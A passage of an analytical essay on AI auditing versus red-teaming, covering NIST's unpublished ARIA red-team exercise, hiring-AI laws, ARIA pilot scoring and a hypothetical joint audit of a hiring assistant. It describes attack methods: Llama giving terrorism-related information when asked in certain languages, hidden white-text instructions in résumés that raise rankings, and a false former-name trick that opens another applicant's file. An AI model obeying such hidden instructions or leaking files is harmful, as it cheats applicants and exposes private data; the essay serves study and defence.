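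An organiser that controls publication can keep a red-team exercise's findings from the public. This reportedly happened, under political pressure, with an exercise that NIST ran with Humane Intelligence in October 2024 as part of ARIA, a programme for assessing the risks and impacts of AI. According to The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*, about 40 researchers spent two days at a security conference in Arlington, Virginia, attacking several systems, including Meta's Llama model, a generator of video avatars and a product meant to protect other AI systems.

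The testers found 139 new ways round the systems' safeguards. Llama, for instance, gave information about joining terrorist groups when the testers asked in Russian, Marathi, Telugu or Gujarati. They also found that some risk categories in NIST's own framework were too vague to be useful, a finding that would have helped other organisations that rely on the framework.

NIST never published the finished report. People familiar with the matter told *WIRED* that officials wanted to avoid a conflict with the incoming Trump administration. A former NIST employee said publishing such work had also been very difficult under President Biden. NIST and the Department of Commerce declined to comment, so the explanation rests largely on anonymous accounts. Company representatives attended the exercise and could learn from it directly, but makers of similar products and the public could not.

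NIST had no product to sell and was independent of the companies, but its report went unpublished, apparently for political reasons. A tester could reduce the risk of findings going unpublished by agreeing on a publication date before the work starts, with a short delay for urgent repairs and a narrow exception for details that would help attackers.

### What the work costs the testers

Red-teamers may have to imagine how a trafficker or a racist would use a system, write prompts in that person's voice, and read the results. Gillespie and colleagues quote one tester as saying, "The more sinister your imagination, the better your work." They warn of moral injury, the distress people feel after acting against their own moral code, even for a good purpose.

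There is little research on red-teamers themselves, so much of the essay's argument rests on a comparison with content moderators, who review violent and abusive posts for social media companies. Some moderators have developed post-traumatic stress disorder and sued their employers. The comparison is reasonable, but red-teamers' exposure depends on what they test. Someone testing the hiring assistant for leaked addresses may see nothing disturbing, while someone testing an image generator for child abuse material faces an obvious risk.

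Employment terms affect who gets help. Companies increasingly send the work to outside vendors, often overseas, where testers may have weaker job protection and no access to the developer's counselling. Outside experts may receive credits to use the model, or just prestige, instead of money. Gillespie and colleagues also caution that unused counselling does not prove nobody needed it, since testers may fear for their jobs or feel ashamed to ask.

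They recommend warnings, breaks, the right to refuse particular topics, and contact with other testers. Automation could spare people some of the worst material, but somebody still has to check the judge model's mistakes. A company that considers the work automated may forget to support that person.

### What the laws require

Lawmakers have asked for several quite different kinds of testing.

| Law or bill | What it requires | Method it presupposes | Dates |
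|---|---|---|---|
| New York City's Local Law 144 | Employers that use certain automated hiring tools must commission a bias audit every year and post a summary | Impact ratios by sex and by race or ethnicity | Enforced since July 2023 |
| EU Digital Services Act | The largest online platforms and search engines must assess their risks to society every year and pay for an outside audit | A broad audit using records, interviews and tests | In force |
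| EU AI Act, the most capable general-purpose models | Developers must test their models adversarially and document the tests | Red-teaming | Duties began in August 2025 |
| EU AI Act, high-risk uses | Public bodies and some companies must assess the effect on people's fundamental rights before using a system | A written impact assessment | From December 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Large AI developers must publish a safety framework and hire an outside auditor | A compliance audit against the company's own framework | From January 2027, with audits from January 2028 |
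| California SB 813 | Private bodies approved by the state could certify AI systems | Certification | Not law at the end of 2025 |
| California AB 1405 | AI auditors would have to enrol with the state | Oversight of auditors, whatever their method | Not law at the end of 2025 |

### Local Law 144 in practice

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* is the best-studied of these laws. It requires an independent audit but sets no pass mark, so an employer can publish an impact ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool. The city expected applicants to use the published figures when deciding where to apply, which would lead employers to choose fairer tools.

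In late 2023, Wright and colleagues had 155 students search for the required documents as a job seeker would, spending up to 30 minutes on each of 391 employers. After checking the students' findings and writing to the employers, the researchers had 18 audit reports and 13 notices telling applicants about an automated tool. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in the city, 14 had posted an audit. The sample came mainly from employers that hire Cornell University graduates, and the students couldn't see notices that applicants receive only after applying.

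These figures don't show how many employers broke the law, because employers largely decide for themselves whether it applies. The law covers a tool whose score or ranking is the only factor in a decision, outweighs every other factor, or overrules a conclusion that someone reached by other means. An employer whose recruiters give a hiring assistant's ranking more weight than anything else therefore needs an audit, while another that buys the same assistant but says its recruiters give more weight to cover letters doesn't. An outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer broke the law or wasn't covered by it, a situation that Wright and colleagues call "null compliance". Of the 26 employers that answered their letters, 23 said the law didn't apply to them.

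The published results looked very good, with only nine of 386 impact ratios below 0.80. But several auditors told researchers in a companion study that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Some thought that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, fell below four-fifths. An employer that publishes a low ratio may help somebody sue it, so its lawyers may prefer the risk of a fine. The fine is $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, which for a single continuing violation comes to at most

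$1,500 × 365 = $547,500 a year.

Selective publication can hide a serious problem. Suppose 100 employers commission audits and 40 get a ratio below 0.80. If the other 60 all publish but only two of the 40 do, the public sees two low results among 62, or about 3%, when the true share is 40%. Nobody knows how closely this hypothetical case resembles New York, but the auditors' accounts suggest a similar pattern there.

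The city lets auditors leave out groups that make up less than 2% of the data, and the published reports omitted 20% of ratios for this reason. Most of the omitted ratios were for Indigenous groups. The rule prevents misleading figures, but it also leaves out some of the people most exposed to discrimination.

Enforcement depended mainly on complaints, but applicants could seldom tell whether a tool had assessed them. The New York State Comptroller reviewed the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and judged it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that the comptroller's staff found 17 potential violations among 32 companies, while the city had found hardly any among the same companies. DCI sells bias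 audits and so benefits from stricter enforcement, but the finding is the comptroller's. The violations are only potential, and 32 companies are too few to estimate a citywide rate.

Local Law 144 created new public evidence. It would have produced more if the city had kept a central register, placed duties on vendors as well as employers, and required every employer with a hiring tool to file a statement, even if it claimed an exemption.

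### European rules for platforms and models

The Digital Services Act requires a much broader audit. Article 37 gives auditors access to a platform's data and premises and lets them question its staff. An auditor can't accept a fee that depends on the result, or audit the same platform for more than ten years in a row. The platform still chooses and pays the auditor. The requirement applies to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, so it wouldn't cover the hypothetical employer's website, though it does cover LinkedIn.

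The EU AI Act regulates models separately from their uses. Under Article 55, developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk" must carry out adversarial testing. The act presumes this risk if training the model took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. According to Stelling and colleagues, developers can show that they comply by signing a code of practice, which requires them to give the EU's AI Office a safety framework. If the hiring assistant runs on one of these models, the developer will have tested the model for large-scale dangers but probably won't have tested the vendor's filter or the employer's database permissions.

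Hiring is a high-risk use under the act, so the vendor will have duties, including risk management and testing. The organisation that uses the system must carry out the impact assessment in Article 27, which describes who will be affected, what harm they might suffer and how people will oversee the software. This duty covers public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and certain uses in banking and insurance. A city council that bought the hiring assistant would need an assessment, but an ordinary private employer wouldn't. The act doesn't require an outside auditor to check the assessment.

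These high-risk duties were originally due in August 2026. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending law has postponed them to December 2027 for uses such as hiring and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

### Audits of a company's own promises

Illinois is the third American state, after California and New York, to impose safety and transparency duties on large AI developers, and the first to require a yearly independent audit of their compliance (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* (2026) explains that the audit duty applies to developers that build the most advanced models and had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, with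 penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

The auditors will check whether each company has followed its own framework for preventing catastrophes. *Show Your Work* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026) lists the risks the framework must cover, such as a model that helps someone build a weapon, carries out an attack autonomously or escapes its developer's control. The audits do not cover bias in a hiring tool.

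An audit of this kind is only as demanding as the promises it checks. The twelve frameworks that Stelling and colleagues assessed had a median score of 18%, and the best, Anthropic's, scored 34%. Many used phrases such as "may consider" for decisions as important as pausing development. If a company promises only to consider a pause, an auditor can confirm that it did so but can hardly object to the outcome. The benchmark was strict, because it came partly from industries with decades of practice, such as aviation and nuclear power. Companies may also have revised their frameworks since.

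The Illinois law could encourage vaguer promises, because precise ones are easier to break. California's SB 53 has the same weakness. It allows fines of up to $1 million when a company violates its own framework, but Stelling and colleagues say it is unclear what counts as a violation. A regulator could avoid the problem by setting some minimum commitments itself.

Two other Californian proposals deal with the auditors. SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would have let the attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI systems, and would have given developers of certified systems some protection in lawsuits. This protection would have rewarded developers for seeking an outside check, but certifiers might have competed for customers by being lenient. AB 1405 would create a public register of AI auditors and a way to report their misconduct. An employer could look up a firm before hiring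 it, although registration wouldn't prove that the firm's methods were good.

### The pledges of September 2026

In September 2026, two months after the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies. His essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) committed Anthropic to allowing this whether or not others followed. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same, according to the news agency ANI. An embedded evaluator could read logs as they accumulate and question staff on the day of an alarm. But after months of working alongside the staff, the evaluator may come to share their assumptions, and the company still controls access to the building.

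On 29 September, President Trump and six technology companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press and Forbes, the accord calls for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. It is voluntary, and courts cannot enforce it.

The September reports describe commitments, not completed evaluations. METR's six days at OpenAI's offices came before the pledge, so they don't show that OpenAI has kept it. A company could show that it has kept its pledge by naming its evaluators and publishing the terms they work under, including what they can see, whether they can stop a test, and whether they can publish a finding over the company's objection.

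## What happened when both were run on the same systems?

In a published trial, NIST tested the same AI applications with scripted prompts, red-teaming and use by ordinary people. It worked out detailed scores for three examples, and a different kind of test gave the highest risk score in each. This suggests the tests find different problems, but the trial was small, and some of the differences come from how NIST calculated the scores.

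### The ARIA pilot

The trial was a pilot for ARIA, the same NIST programme whose October 2024 red-teaming report went unpublished. According to GovCIO Media & Research's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated*, NIST's earlier evaluations focused on accuracy, bias or particular technical abilities.

*Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025) reports that five organisations submitted seven applications, all chatbots built on language models, for three tasks: discussing television series without giving away the plot, planning meals around a user's diet, and planning travel.

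NIST tested them at three levels. At one level, which NIST calls model testing, an engineer typically ran a script of fixed prompts. The full pilot report, NIST (2025), lists these prompts, and there are only three for television, five for travel and eight for meals. One asks who Monica's love interests are in *Friends*, and another asks how to make hamburgers and hot dogs for someone with a nut allergy.

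The red teamers had to break each application's guardrails, the rules about what it may tell a user and what it must withhold. With the television application, they could succeed by getting it to reveal an ending or to withhold something harmless, such as which other shows an actor has been in. An application that refused everything would therefore also have failed.

The field testers, who had no such aim, chatted about a topic of their choice, then used the applications to find out about a series, plan a meal and plan a trip. They stopped when they had what they needed and afterwards filled in a questionnaire.

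*Branching Out* (Greenberg, Hall and colleagues, 2025) reports that the pilot collected opinions from 51 red teamers and 19 field testers. Even if all 19 field testers had used the same application, they would have had an 83% chance of missing a problem that affects one user in a hundred (0.99¹⁹).

Seven annotators also read 508 dialogues and answered set questions about them, such as whether the application had broken a guardrail or given out-of-date information. Greenberg and colleagues report 196 annotated sessions, but that figure probably covers only the three published examples.

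### How a measurement tree works

NIST combined all these answers into one number with a measurement tree, a diagram in which each point summarises the points below it. The answers are at the bottom, converted to a scale from 0 to 10 on which higher numbers mean a greater risk that the application doesn't do its job properly or dependably. NIST calls this risk "validity and reliability".

The travel planner's red-teaming score shows the steps. The annotators' answers to eight questions average out at 3.52. The red teamers' own answers came from two questions, one about how many attacks had succeeded (1.98) and one about how irrelevant the responses were (2.50), which average 2.24. The red-teaming score is the average of the two groups:

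(3.52 + 2.24) ÷ 2 = 2.88.

NIST calculated a field-testing score in much the same way. The score for fixed prompts uses only the annotators' answers, because no user took part. The overall score, at the top of the tree, is the highest of the three, and Greenberg and colleagues state this rule explicitly. The table also shows what a simple average would have given.

| | Travel planner (A) | Television (B) | Meal planner (C) |
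|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed prompts | 0.72 | 2.29 | 6.30 |
| Red-teaming | 2.88 | 3.55 | 3.39 |
| Field testing | 2.36 | 4.29 | 2.80 |
| Overall score (the highest) | 2.88 | 4.29 | 6.30 |
| Average of the three | 1.99 | 3.38 | 4.16 |

The travel planner's overall score came from red-teaming, the television application's from field testing, and the meal planner's from the fixed prompts. Averaging would have cut the meal planner's score by about a third, because its better results with people would have offset its poor result on the fixed prompts.

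There is a good argument for taking the highest score, since good results on other tests don't make a serious problem go away. But the rule ignores every result except the worst. The meal planner's red-teaming score could have risen from 3.39 to 6.29 without changing its overall score.

The highest of several uncertain numbers also tends to be too high. Suppose an application's true score is 3 on every test, but each measurement is equally likely to come out at 2 or 4. At least one of the three will be 4 seven times out of eight, so the overall score will average

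(7/8 × 4) + (1/8 × 2) = 3.75.

NIST didn't carry this kind of uncertainty through the tree and has left that for future work. It also warns that comparisons across the three examples aren't meaningful, since each involved a different application and a different task. The table is therefore not evidence that the meal planner is more than twice as risky as the travel planner.

### Why the meal planner did so badly on fixed prompts

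The meal planner's score for failing to operate as claimed was 9.00 with fixed prompts but only 1.88 in field testing. Greenberg and colleagues suggest three possible reasons. The users may have missed faults that the annotators noticed, the model may perform badly with single automated prompts, or the prompts may not resemble the way people really plan meals.

The wording of the prompts makes the last two more plausible. Several read like mid-conversation replies. One starts with "Actually, this is what I meant", and another complains that the ingredients don't include cheese. If the script sent each of these on its own, the application had no earlier recipe to refer to, so a confused response would have been reasonable.

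Greenberg and colleagues also caution that the high scores came from small samples. The meal planner's overall score of 6.30 may therefore reflect the eight prompts as much as the application. If NIST had used only red-teaming and field testing, the overall score would have been 3.39.

### Why field testing set the television score

The television application's result depends on NIST's choice to summarise the field testers' answers with the median, the middle value when the answers are put in order. NIST used the mean for the red teamers' answers.

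| Field testers' view of the television application | Risk score |
|---|---|
| Unhelpful | 5.00 |
| Incomplete | 5.00 |
| Dissatisfying | 5.00 |
| Inaccurate | 1.67 |
| Revealed spoilers | 0.00 |

The median of these five scores is 5.00 and the mean is 3.33. Using the mean, and leaving everything else the same, the field-testing score would have been

(3.58 + 3.33) ÷ 2 = 3.46,

where 3.58 is the annotators' score. That is below the red-teaming score of 3.55, so red-teaming would have set the overall score.

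The typical tester gave the application 5.00, the middle of the scale, finding it neither helpful nor unhelpful. The same testers gave it the best possible score on spoilers, which its guardrails were meant to prevent. Its users were mostly unimpressed, but a reader who saw only the overall score of 4.29 might assume that it had leaked plots to ordinary viewers.

The median of zero also doesn't prove that nobody saw a spoiler, because a median doesn't reflect how bad the worst answers are. If 19 applicants tried the hypothetical hiring assistant and nine of them saw a stranger's file, the median answer to "Did you see someone else's file?" would still be no. Medians are useful for summarising opinions when a few people give extreme ratings, but they are poor at detecting severe failures.

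### How much a successful attack counts

Only about 31% of the travel planner's red-teaming score of 2.88 measures how well it resisted attack, though readers would probably assume the whole score does. The red teamers' count of successful attacks makes up a quarter of the score. The annotators' guardrail question makes up another sixteenth, because it is one of eight questions that together make up half. The remaining 69% comes from questions about things like unnatural dialogue, out-of-date information and irrelevant responses.

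Suppose the travel planner's guardrails had failed completely, and both of these items had scored 10 while the other answers stayed the same. The red-teaming score would have been

2.88 + (10 − 3.87) ÷ 16 + (10 − 1.98) ÷ 4 = 5.27.

Greenberg and colleagues describe scores of 4.29 and 6.30 as moderate risk, so by that standard a complete failure of the guardrails would still count as moderate, though in practice some of the other answers would probably have got worse too. But taking the highest score at the top of the tree doesn't help if the averages below have already diluted a serious finding.

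The tree at least lets a reader find this out, because NIST published the scores for each question. Without them, nobody could have recalculated anything. An employer that received a similar score for the hiring assistant should find the question about leaked files before looking at the total.

### The same question asked of attackers and ordinary users

The three tests used different sets of questions, so even a single application's scores aren't fully comparable across them. A safer comparison uses one question that annotators answered at all three levels.

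| Question and test | Travel planner | Television | Meal planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guardrail violation, fixed prompts | 3.00 | 5.00 | 5.33 |
| Guardrail violation, red-teaming | 3.87 | 5.40 | 4.24 |
| Guardrail violation, field testing | 3.42 | 3.26 | 2.50 |
| Out-of-date information, fixed prompts | 0.00 | 2.17 | 4.24 |
| Out-of-date information, red-teaming | 3.18 | 3.59 | 3.35 |
| Out-of-date information, field testing | 2.81 | 4.11 | 5.12 |

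Guardrail violations scored higher in red-teaming than in field testing for all three applications, which is unsurprising because red teamers were trying to cause them. Out-of-date information scored higher in field testing for two of the three. Someone planning a real dinner or choosing a series might well want current facts, which red teamers had no particular reason to ask for.

This is the pilot's best evidence that the two methods complement each other, but it is weak. The difference for the travel planner's guardrails is less than half a point, and there is no measure of uncertainty, so some of these differences could be due to chance.

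The field tests also show why it helps to have both users and annotators. Annotators who judged the field testers' conversations gave the meal planner 5.12 for out-of-date information, but the testers themselves gave it only 2.03 for inaccuracy. The questions aren't identical, but a user who asks for advice often can't tell when it is wrong. If the hiring assistant gave an applicant last year's deadline, the applicant might rate the conversation as very helpful.

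### Spoilers and recipes as stand-ins

NIST told the red teamers that television spoilers stood in for private, proprietary or dangerous information. The meal planner stood in for risks of personalisation, such as harmful bias, and the travel planner stood in for AI models that confidently state falsehoods.

With stand-ins, testers don't have to read anything disturbing, and an organiser can publish a successful attack without helping a criminal. The travel task is also close to what it represents, since a claim that you can drive from San Diego to Honolulu is a confidently stated falsehood.

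The other two are further away. A developer may spend months training a model to refuse questions about weapons and almost no time on spoilers, so the model could protect one kind of information well and the other badly. The hiring assistant might keep a plot twist secret and still reveal an applicant's address.

The meal planner is an even weaker test of bias. Ignoring a user's nut allergy is a bad mistake, but it isn't unequal treatment unless the application makes such mistakes more often for some groups than others. An auditor could test for that by comparing, for example, how often it got halal and vegetarian requests wrong. That would need many more conversations, and the published scores don't separate users by group. We therefore learn almost nothing from the pilot about discrimination, the subject of most of the audits described earlier.

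### The annotators' judgments

The annotators made 1,582 sets of judgments, of which 964 were for risk, or about two for each dialogue, and only 65 were for the quality of the content. The tree gives each question equal weight within its group, regardless of how many judgments were made for it.

NIST's annotation tables show how many times annotators chose each answer, but not how often two annotators agreed about the same dialogue. When annotators reached the question of whether an application had violated a guardrail, they answered yes 185 times, no 445 times and "unable to determine" 111 times (15%).

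A separate set of "calibrated" answers has 49 yeses and 218 noes. Calibration usually means that annotators compare their judgments and agree on a common standard. Yeses make up 18% of this set, compared with 29% of the definite answers in the uncalibrated one. The common standard may have lowered the share, but the two sets may also cover different dialogues.

Totals like these can't replace a measure of agreement. If two annotators each find violations in 20 out of 100 dialogues, they may have picked the same 20 and agreed on all 100, or picked entirely different ones and disagreed on 40.

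For low-value information, all three applications scored 4.69 in red-teaming, and 7.41, 7.42 and 7.42 in field testing. Three different models doing three different jobs are unlikely to be so equally long-winded. The small number of judgments, or the way NIST converted them into scores, probably hid any differences. But the question about low-value information still raised every application's score.

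After the testing was over, NIST also decided which questions would count towards the score. It plans to make that decision when designing future evaluations, and to consider weighting some questions more than others. Making these choices in advance would prevent the problem that arises when an auditor picks a norm after seeing the data.

### Testing applications that people already use

People used the ARIA applications only as part of the test. In its plan for the pilot, NIST defined field testing as regular use in "pseudo-real world conditions". The testers weren't necessarily planning to travel or cook. The questionnaire asked how likely they were to prepare the recommended meal, but not whether they prepared it or whether it made anyone ill. The pilot also had no equivalent of the recruiters who use a hiring assistant or the employer that sets its instructions. It therefore combined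 red-teaming with a user study, which covers much less than a sociotechnical audit.

Singapore's Global AI Assurance Pilot (2025) instead paired testers with applications in real use. Testers can interview the staff who operate such an application, and the application may have records of what happened to its users. But applications that do different jobs for different users are hard to compare, whereas ARIA could at least give every travel planner the same task.

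In a much smaller exercise, NORC, an American research organisation, combined both kinds of question in one session, using 28 prompts to test its health-related AI system, THIA. Testers used some prompts to try to push the system past its limits or to check how it handled personal data. They used others to check whether people of different races, ethnicities and incomes got answers of similar quality, and whether the system answered consistently when a question was repeated or reworded. NORC calls all of this red-teaming, although the comparison between groups is a form of auditing.

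The testers came from outside the THIA project team and included people playing ordinary users, so they may well have noticed things that its developers had overlooked. But 28 prompts are too few to estimate a failure rate. Even if every prompt had independently tested the same fault and none had failed, the true rate could have been as high as about 10%, at 95% confidence. The prompts were also divided among three subjects, which leaves even fewer for comparing groups. NORC could reasonably use an exercise of this size to find faults to fix, but not to show that THIA treats people equally.

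NIST has since turned to guidance for other evaluators. It published a manual on planning ARIA-style evaluations in September 2026, and from August to early October it took public comments on TEVV-Athlon, a draft evaluation framework. An organisation that follows the ARIA approach would learn more than NIST did from the pilot if it tested a product already in use, recruited enough users to compare groups, and set its scoring rules before testing began.

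## How could one process combine them, and what speaks against it?

In the ARIA pilot, NIST combined the different tests mainly when it calculated the scores. An organisation could also connect an audit and a red-team exercise earlier, by planning them together or by passing findings between them while both are running. Most published proposals do this by making one method part of the other.

### Attacks as a step in an audit

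In *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020), Raji and colleagues proposed an audit that companies would carry out on their own AI products. It has five stages: scoping, mapping, artifact collection, testing and reflection. The auditors decide which principles the product should meet, find out how it works and who is responsible for it, and collect the documents they need. They test the product only after these steps, and then compare the results with the original principles.

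Attacks belong to the testing stage. According to teaching slides from the University of Edinburgh, auditors decide what to test first using a failure modes and effects analysis, an engineering method that lists the ways a system could fail and ranks them by risk. The attacks test for vulnerabilities, and the results help the auditors judge how severe each failure would be. The auditors and engineers then write the repair plan together.

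For the hiring assistant, the list would direct most of the attacks at leaks rather than rude replies. But testers who only followed the list would not attack weaknesses it left out, so they also need time to follow their own ideas. Raji and colleagues illustrated the framework with a fictional company and two hypothetical projects. These examples show how the steps fit together, but not whether a company that follows them finds more faults.

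*Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger et al., 2023) sorts tests into three layers. Capability evaluation examines the system on its own, human interaction evaluation examines what happens when people use it, and systemic impact evaluation examines its effects on institutions, the economy and society. A red team that hides an instruction in a résumé is evaluating capability. An experiment that tests whether recruiters notice the altered ranking is a human interaction evaluation. If hundreds of employers bought the same assistant, its mistakes could shut the same people out of a whole line of work, and detecting that would require a systemic impact evaluation.

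A result from one layer can suggest what to look for in the next. For example, if the assistant works worse for one group of users, the group as a whole may later suffer. But the suggestion still needs checking. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025), which summarises the framework, describes capability tests as early signs of possible harm that can't prove actual harm on their own.

Testers have paid less attention to the other two layers. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), a fairness audit of a public employment agency, cites an analysis of 791 AI evaluation measures, which found that evaluations mostly cover models and their outputs. The audit used the agency's records from the entire recruitment process to measure what a test of the model alone would have missed.

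### Red teams that question the organisation

Other proposals widen red-teaming until it covers much of what a sociotechnical audit does. Majumdar and colleagues want red teams to attack the model and also question the whole system at seven stages, from inception to retirement. Before anyone builds the hiring assistant, the red team would ask the employer what the assistant must never do. At the design stage, it would ask whether recruiters might come to rely too much on the rankings.

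*From Battlefield to Boardroom* (2026) turns this kind of questioning into a procedure with six components. In one, the red team lists the assumptions behind a project and sorts them into documented, inferred, asserted and contradicted. A vendor's claim that recruiters read every application is only "asserted" until somebody watches the recruiters work, and it becomes "contradicted" if they read just the first page. In another, the red team traces who can explain, override or repair a decision.

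Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues reached a similar view in *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest* (2025), after conducting 26 interviews and observing three public red-teaming events. They found that in most exercises, the organisers gather a group of critical thinkers, give them access to a system, ask them to make it misbehave, and analyse the results. The public therefore tests only systems that companies have already built. Singh and colleagues want red teams to also examine the organisation that builds a model and the society that uses it. Safety researchers took this approach to the Three Mile Island and Challenger accidents when they examined how people's normal routines had contributed.

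Singh and colleagues also recount a case that shows why a repair for bias needs adversarial testing. In February 2024, Google's Gemini produced pictures of multiracial Nazi-era German soldiers. Most people attributed this to hidden words that Google's software added to image requests so that, for example, pictures of chief executives wouldn't all show white men. An auditor who checked only the pictures of chief executives would have approved the repair, but a red team that knew about it could have looked for requests where adding diversity makes no sense.

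A broader red-team exercise still doesn't measure how often something goes wrong. An employer might also commission one and mistake it for an audit. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) reports broad support for large-scale red-teaming by outsiders, but few attempts to do it.

### A trial that divided the work between people and AI

*Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (Park, Barreto and colleagues, 2026) treats red-teaming as a form of auditing and divides the work between people and AI. One AI helper suggests attacks, another flags possible failures, and a third drafts the report. A person chooses the attacks, reads the responses and makes the final judgment. A fourth helper groups the finished reports for the company's staff, who decide which findings matter.

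Park and colleagues tested this with 71 students on one course at an American university, most of whom had never red-teamed before. Each student attacked a shopping chatbot for 12 minutes with the AI helpers and 12 minutes without, and about half had the helpers first. The average attack success rate was 14.2% with help and 4.0% without. In total, 51 of 310 attempts succeeded with help and 11 of 248 without, but 35 students had no success either way.

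With the helpers, students also tried more types of attack, an average of 3.3 each instead of 2.5. Without help, only two of the 71 directly asked the chatbot for private information. But the class as a whole had tried every type even without the helpers, so an organiser with enough testers might get the same range from people alone.

The rise in the success rate is hard to interpret because the students judged their own attacks, and in the assisted exchanges they saw the AI's assessment first. The AI flagged a failure in 275 of the 310 assisted exchanges, and the students chose the same failure category in 264 of those. They rated 133 exchanges as high or critical in severity but counted only 51 attacks as successful, so at least 82 exchanges had a serious rating without a successful attack. This suggests that students often kept the AI's labels without much thought. They also submitted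 150 of 160 AI-drafted reports unchanged.

The students may have written better attacks, or they may have become more willing to call a response a failure. Park and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest having experts judge the conversations without knowing which ones involved AI help. The helpers and the chatbot all ran on Google's Gemini 2.5 models, so they may also have shared blind spots.

One of the attack types was a paired test that used invented customers instead of job applicants. A student can find a pair of unequal answers in 12 minutes, but measuring a disparity takes many pairs. The trial is therefore better evidence about searching for failures than about auditing.

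Park and colleagues also interviewed four specialists who evaluate AI for online retail, and had them examine the students' results. One started with the most common type of failure and another with the most severe. A third would have escalated privacy and fairness failures even if they were rare. The specialists also wanted to rerun a successful attack after a repair, which is possible only if the testers keep an exact record of the attack.

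### A joint process for the hiring assistant

The process below is hypothetical, and its numbers are invented. The auditors and the red team plan together and exchange findings, but test separately.

The employer, the vendor, some recruiters and some past applicants first draw up one map of harms. The two teams then investigate different questions about each harm.

| Harm | Question for the auditors | Question for the red team |
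|---|---|---|
| A stranger sees an applicant's file | How often does the chat window open the wrong file? | Can an applicant make it do so on purpose? |
| An applicant cheats the ranking | How many résumés contain hidden instructions, and did they work? | Which hidden instructions move a résumé up? |
| Women get fewer interviews | How large is the gap, and at which stage does it arise? | Can a recruiter make the assistant favour men without saying so? |
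| The chat window gives wrong advice | Who receives it, and do they give up? | What makes the assistant invent a deadline? |

The teams then work separately for four weeks. The auditors use the employer's records, while the red team attacks a copy of the assistant filled with invented applicants. The teams don't exchange ordinary findings, because early suggestions can narrow a search. Six students in Park and colleagues' trial said the AI's suggestions had influenced their own attacks in this way. If either team finds a severe failure, it tells the employer and the other team the same day.

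When they meet, the red team reports that white text on a white background, which recruiters can't see, can push a résumé up the ranking. The auditors now have a question about prevalence. They search last year's 6,000 applications and find hidden instructions in 30, of which the assistant had shortlisted 24. They remove the hidden text from those 24 and run the ranking again, and only 6 make the shortlist. The hidden text therefore changed the result for 18 applications, or

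18 ÷ 6,000 = 0.3%.

If the shortlist has a fixed length, 18 other applicants lost their places. The red team couldn't have learned this from a copy of the system, and the auditors wouldn't have known to look for white text. The figure is a minimum because the search covers only the tricks the red team described.

The auditors have found that the chat assistant gave wrong answers about an application's status in 60 of 2,000 conversations with women (3%) and 20 of 2,000 with men (1%). Many of the women had changed their surnames. When the name in the chat doesn't match the applicant's file, the assistant looks for the nearest match among all the files.

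The red team then knows where to look. A tester writes that she has recently married and gives another applicant's name as her former name. The assistant opens that applicant's file in 12 of 50 attempts. The auditors then search the real logs for conversations in which the assistant opened a file that didn't belong to the person logged in.

The vendor could stop the attack by refusing every request where the names don't match. All 50 attempts would then fail, but women who had changed their names would get no answer. Looking up files by account number would be better because it solves both problems. On its own, the red team would have approved either repair, so both teams need to test again.

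The teams also have to label their test conversations. Suppose the red team had made its earlier 400 attempts on the live system, with 8 leaks, and the logs also contained 50,000 ordinary conversations with one leak. An auditor who counted everything would get a rate of

9 ÷ 50,400 = 0.018%,

about nine times the true rate in ordinary use.

Each team has its own rule for when to stop. The auditors decide in advance how many applicants to include and stop when they reach that number. If they instead checked for a gap five times at equal intervals and stopped at the first significant result, the risk of a false alarm would rise from 5% to about 14%. The red team can end an attack as soon as it can reproduce a leak. It ends the whole exercise when its allotted days run out, and reports any route on the map that it didn't try.

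The employer receives two reports. The auditors' report covers the gap in shortlisting and the rates of wrong answers and hidden text. The red team's report includes whether the repairs held.

### Staff may hide weaknesses

Feffer and colleagues cite a warning from Wood and Duggan, two specialists in computer security, that red-teaming "is not an audit". If people treat it as one, they may share less information about possible vulnerabilities. A database engineer might tell a friendly red team about a permission she has never fixed, but she has a reason to keep quiet if the conversation could lead to an official finding against her department.

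The two methods also have different purposes in traditional security work. A guide from the red team at Sandia National Laboratories, an American government research centre, recommends an audit for clients who want to know whether they comply with a standard, and a red team for those who face capable or adaptive attackers. Wood and Duggan's *Red Teaming of Advanced Information Assurance Concepts*, which describes five projects, adds that red-teaming is especially useful while designers can still easily change a system. An official verdict at that stage would be premature and might discourage the designers from talking.

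The employer can reduce this problem by letting staff speak to the red team in confidence. The auditors would learn about the open permission but not who mentioned it. Majumdar and colleagues recommend "blameless transparency", in which people discuss blind spots and bad assumptions without looking for someone to punish. The employer can't promise complete secrecy, though, because it may have to tell applicants about a leak.

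Wood and Duggan's warning is plausible, but it comes from experience, not from a comparison of the two arrangements. Keeping the audit separate also wouldn't remove every reason to hide a fault, because the launch pressure Ren and colleagues described is a problem with or without an audit.

### Publicity, money and skills

Audits work partly through publicity, as the follow-up to *Gender Shades* suggested, while a published attack may help the next attacker. Feffer and colleagues think this risk is one reason companies withhold red-team results. They argue that readers still need to know which harms a team investigated and which it knowingly left out. They also see little risk in publishing what an exercise cost, which would help outsiders plan their own.

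The employer could withhold the wording of the hidden instructions until the vendor has made the repair, but immediately tell the 18 applicants who lost their places, if it can identify them. They can ask for another review without knowing how the trick worked.

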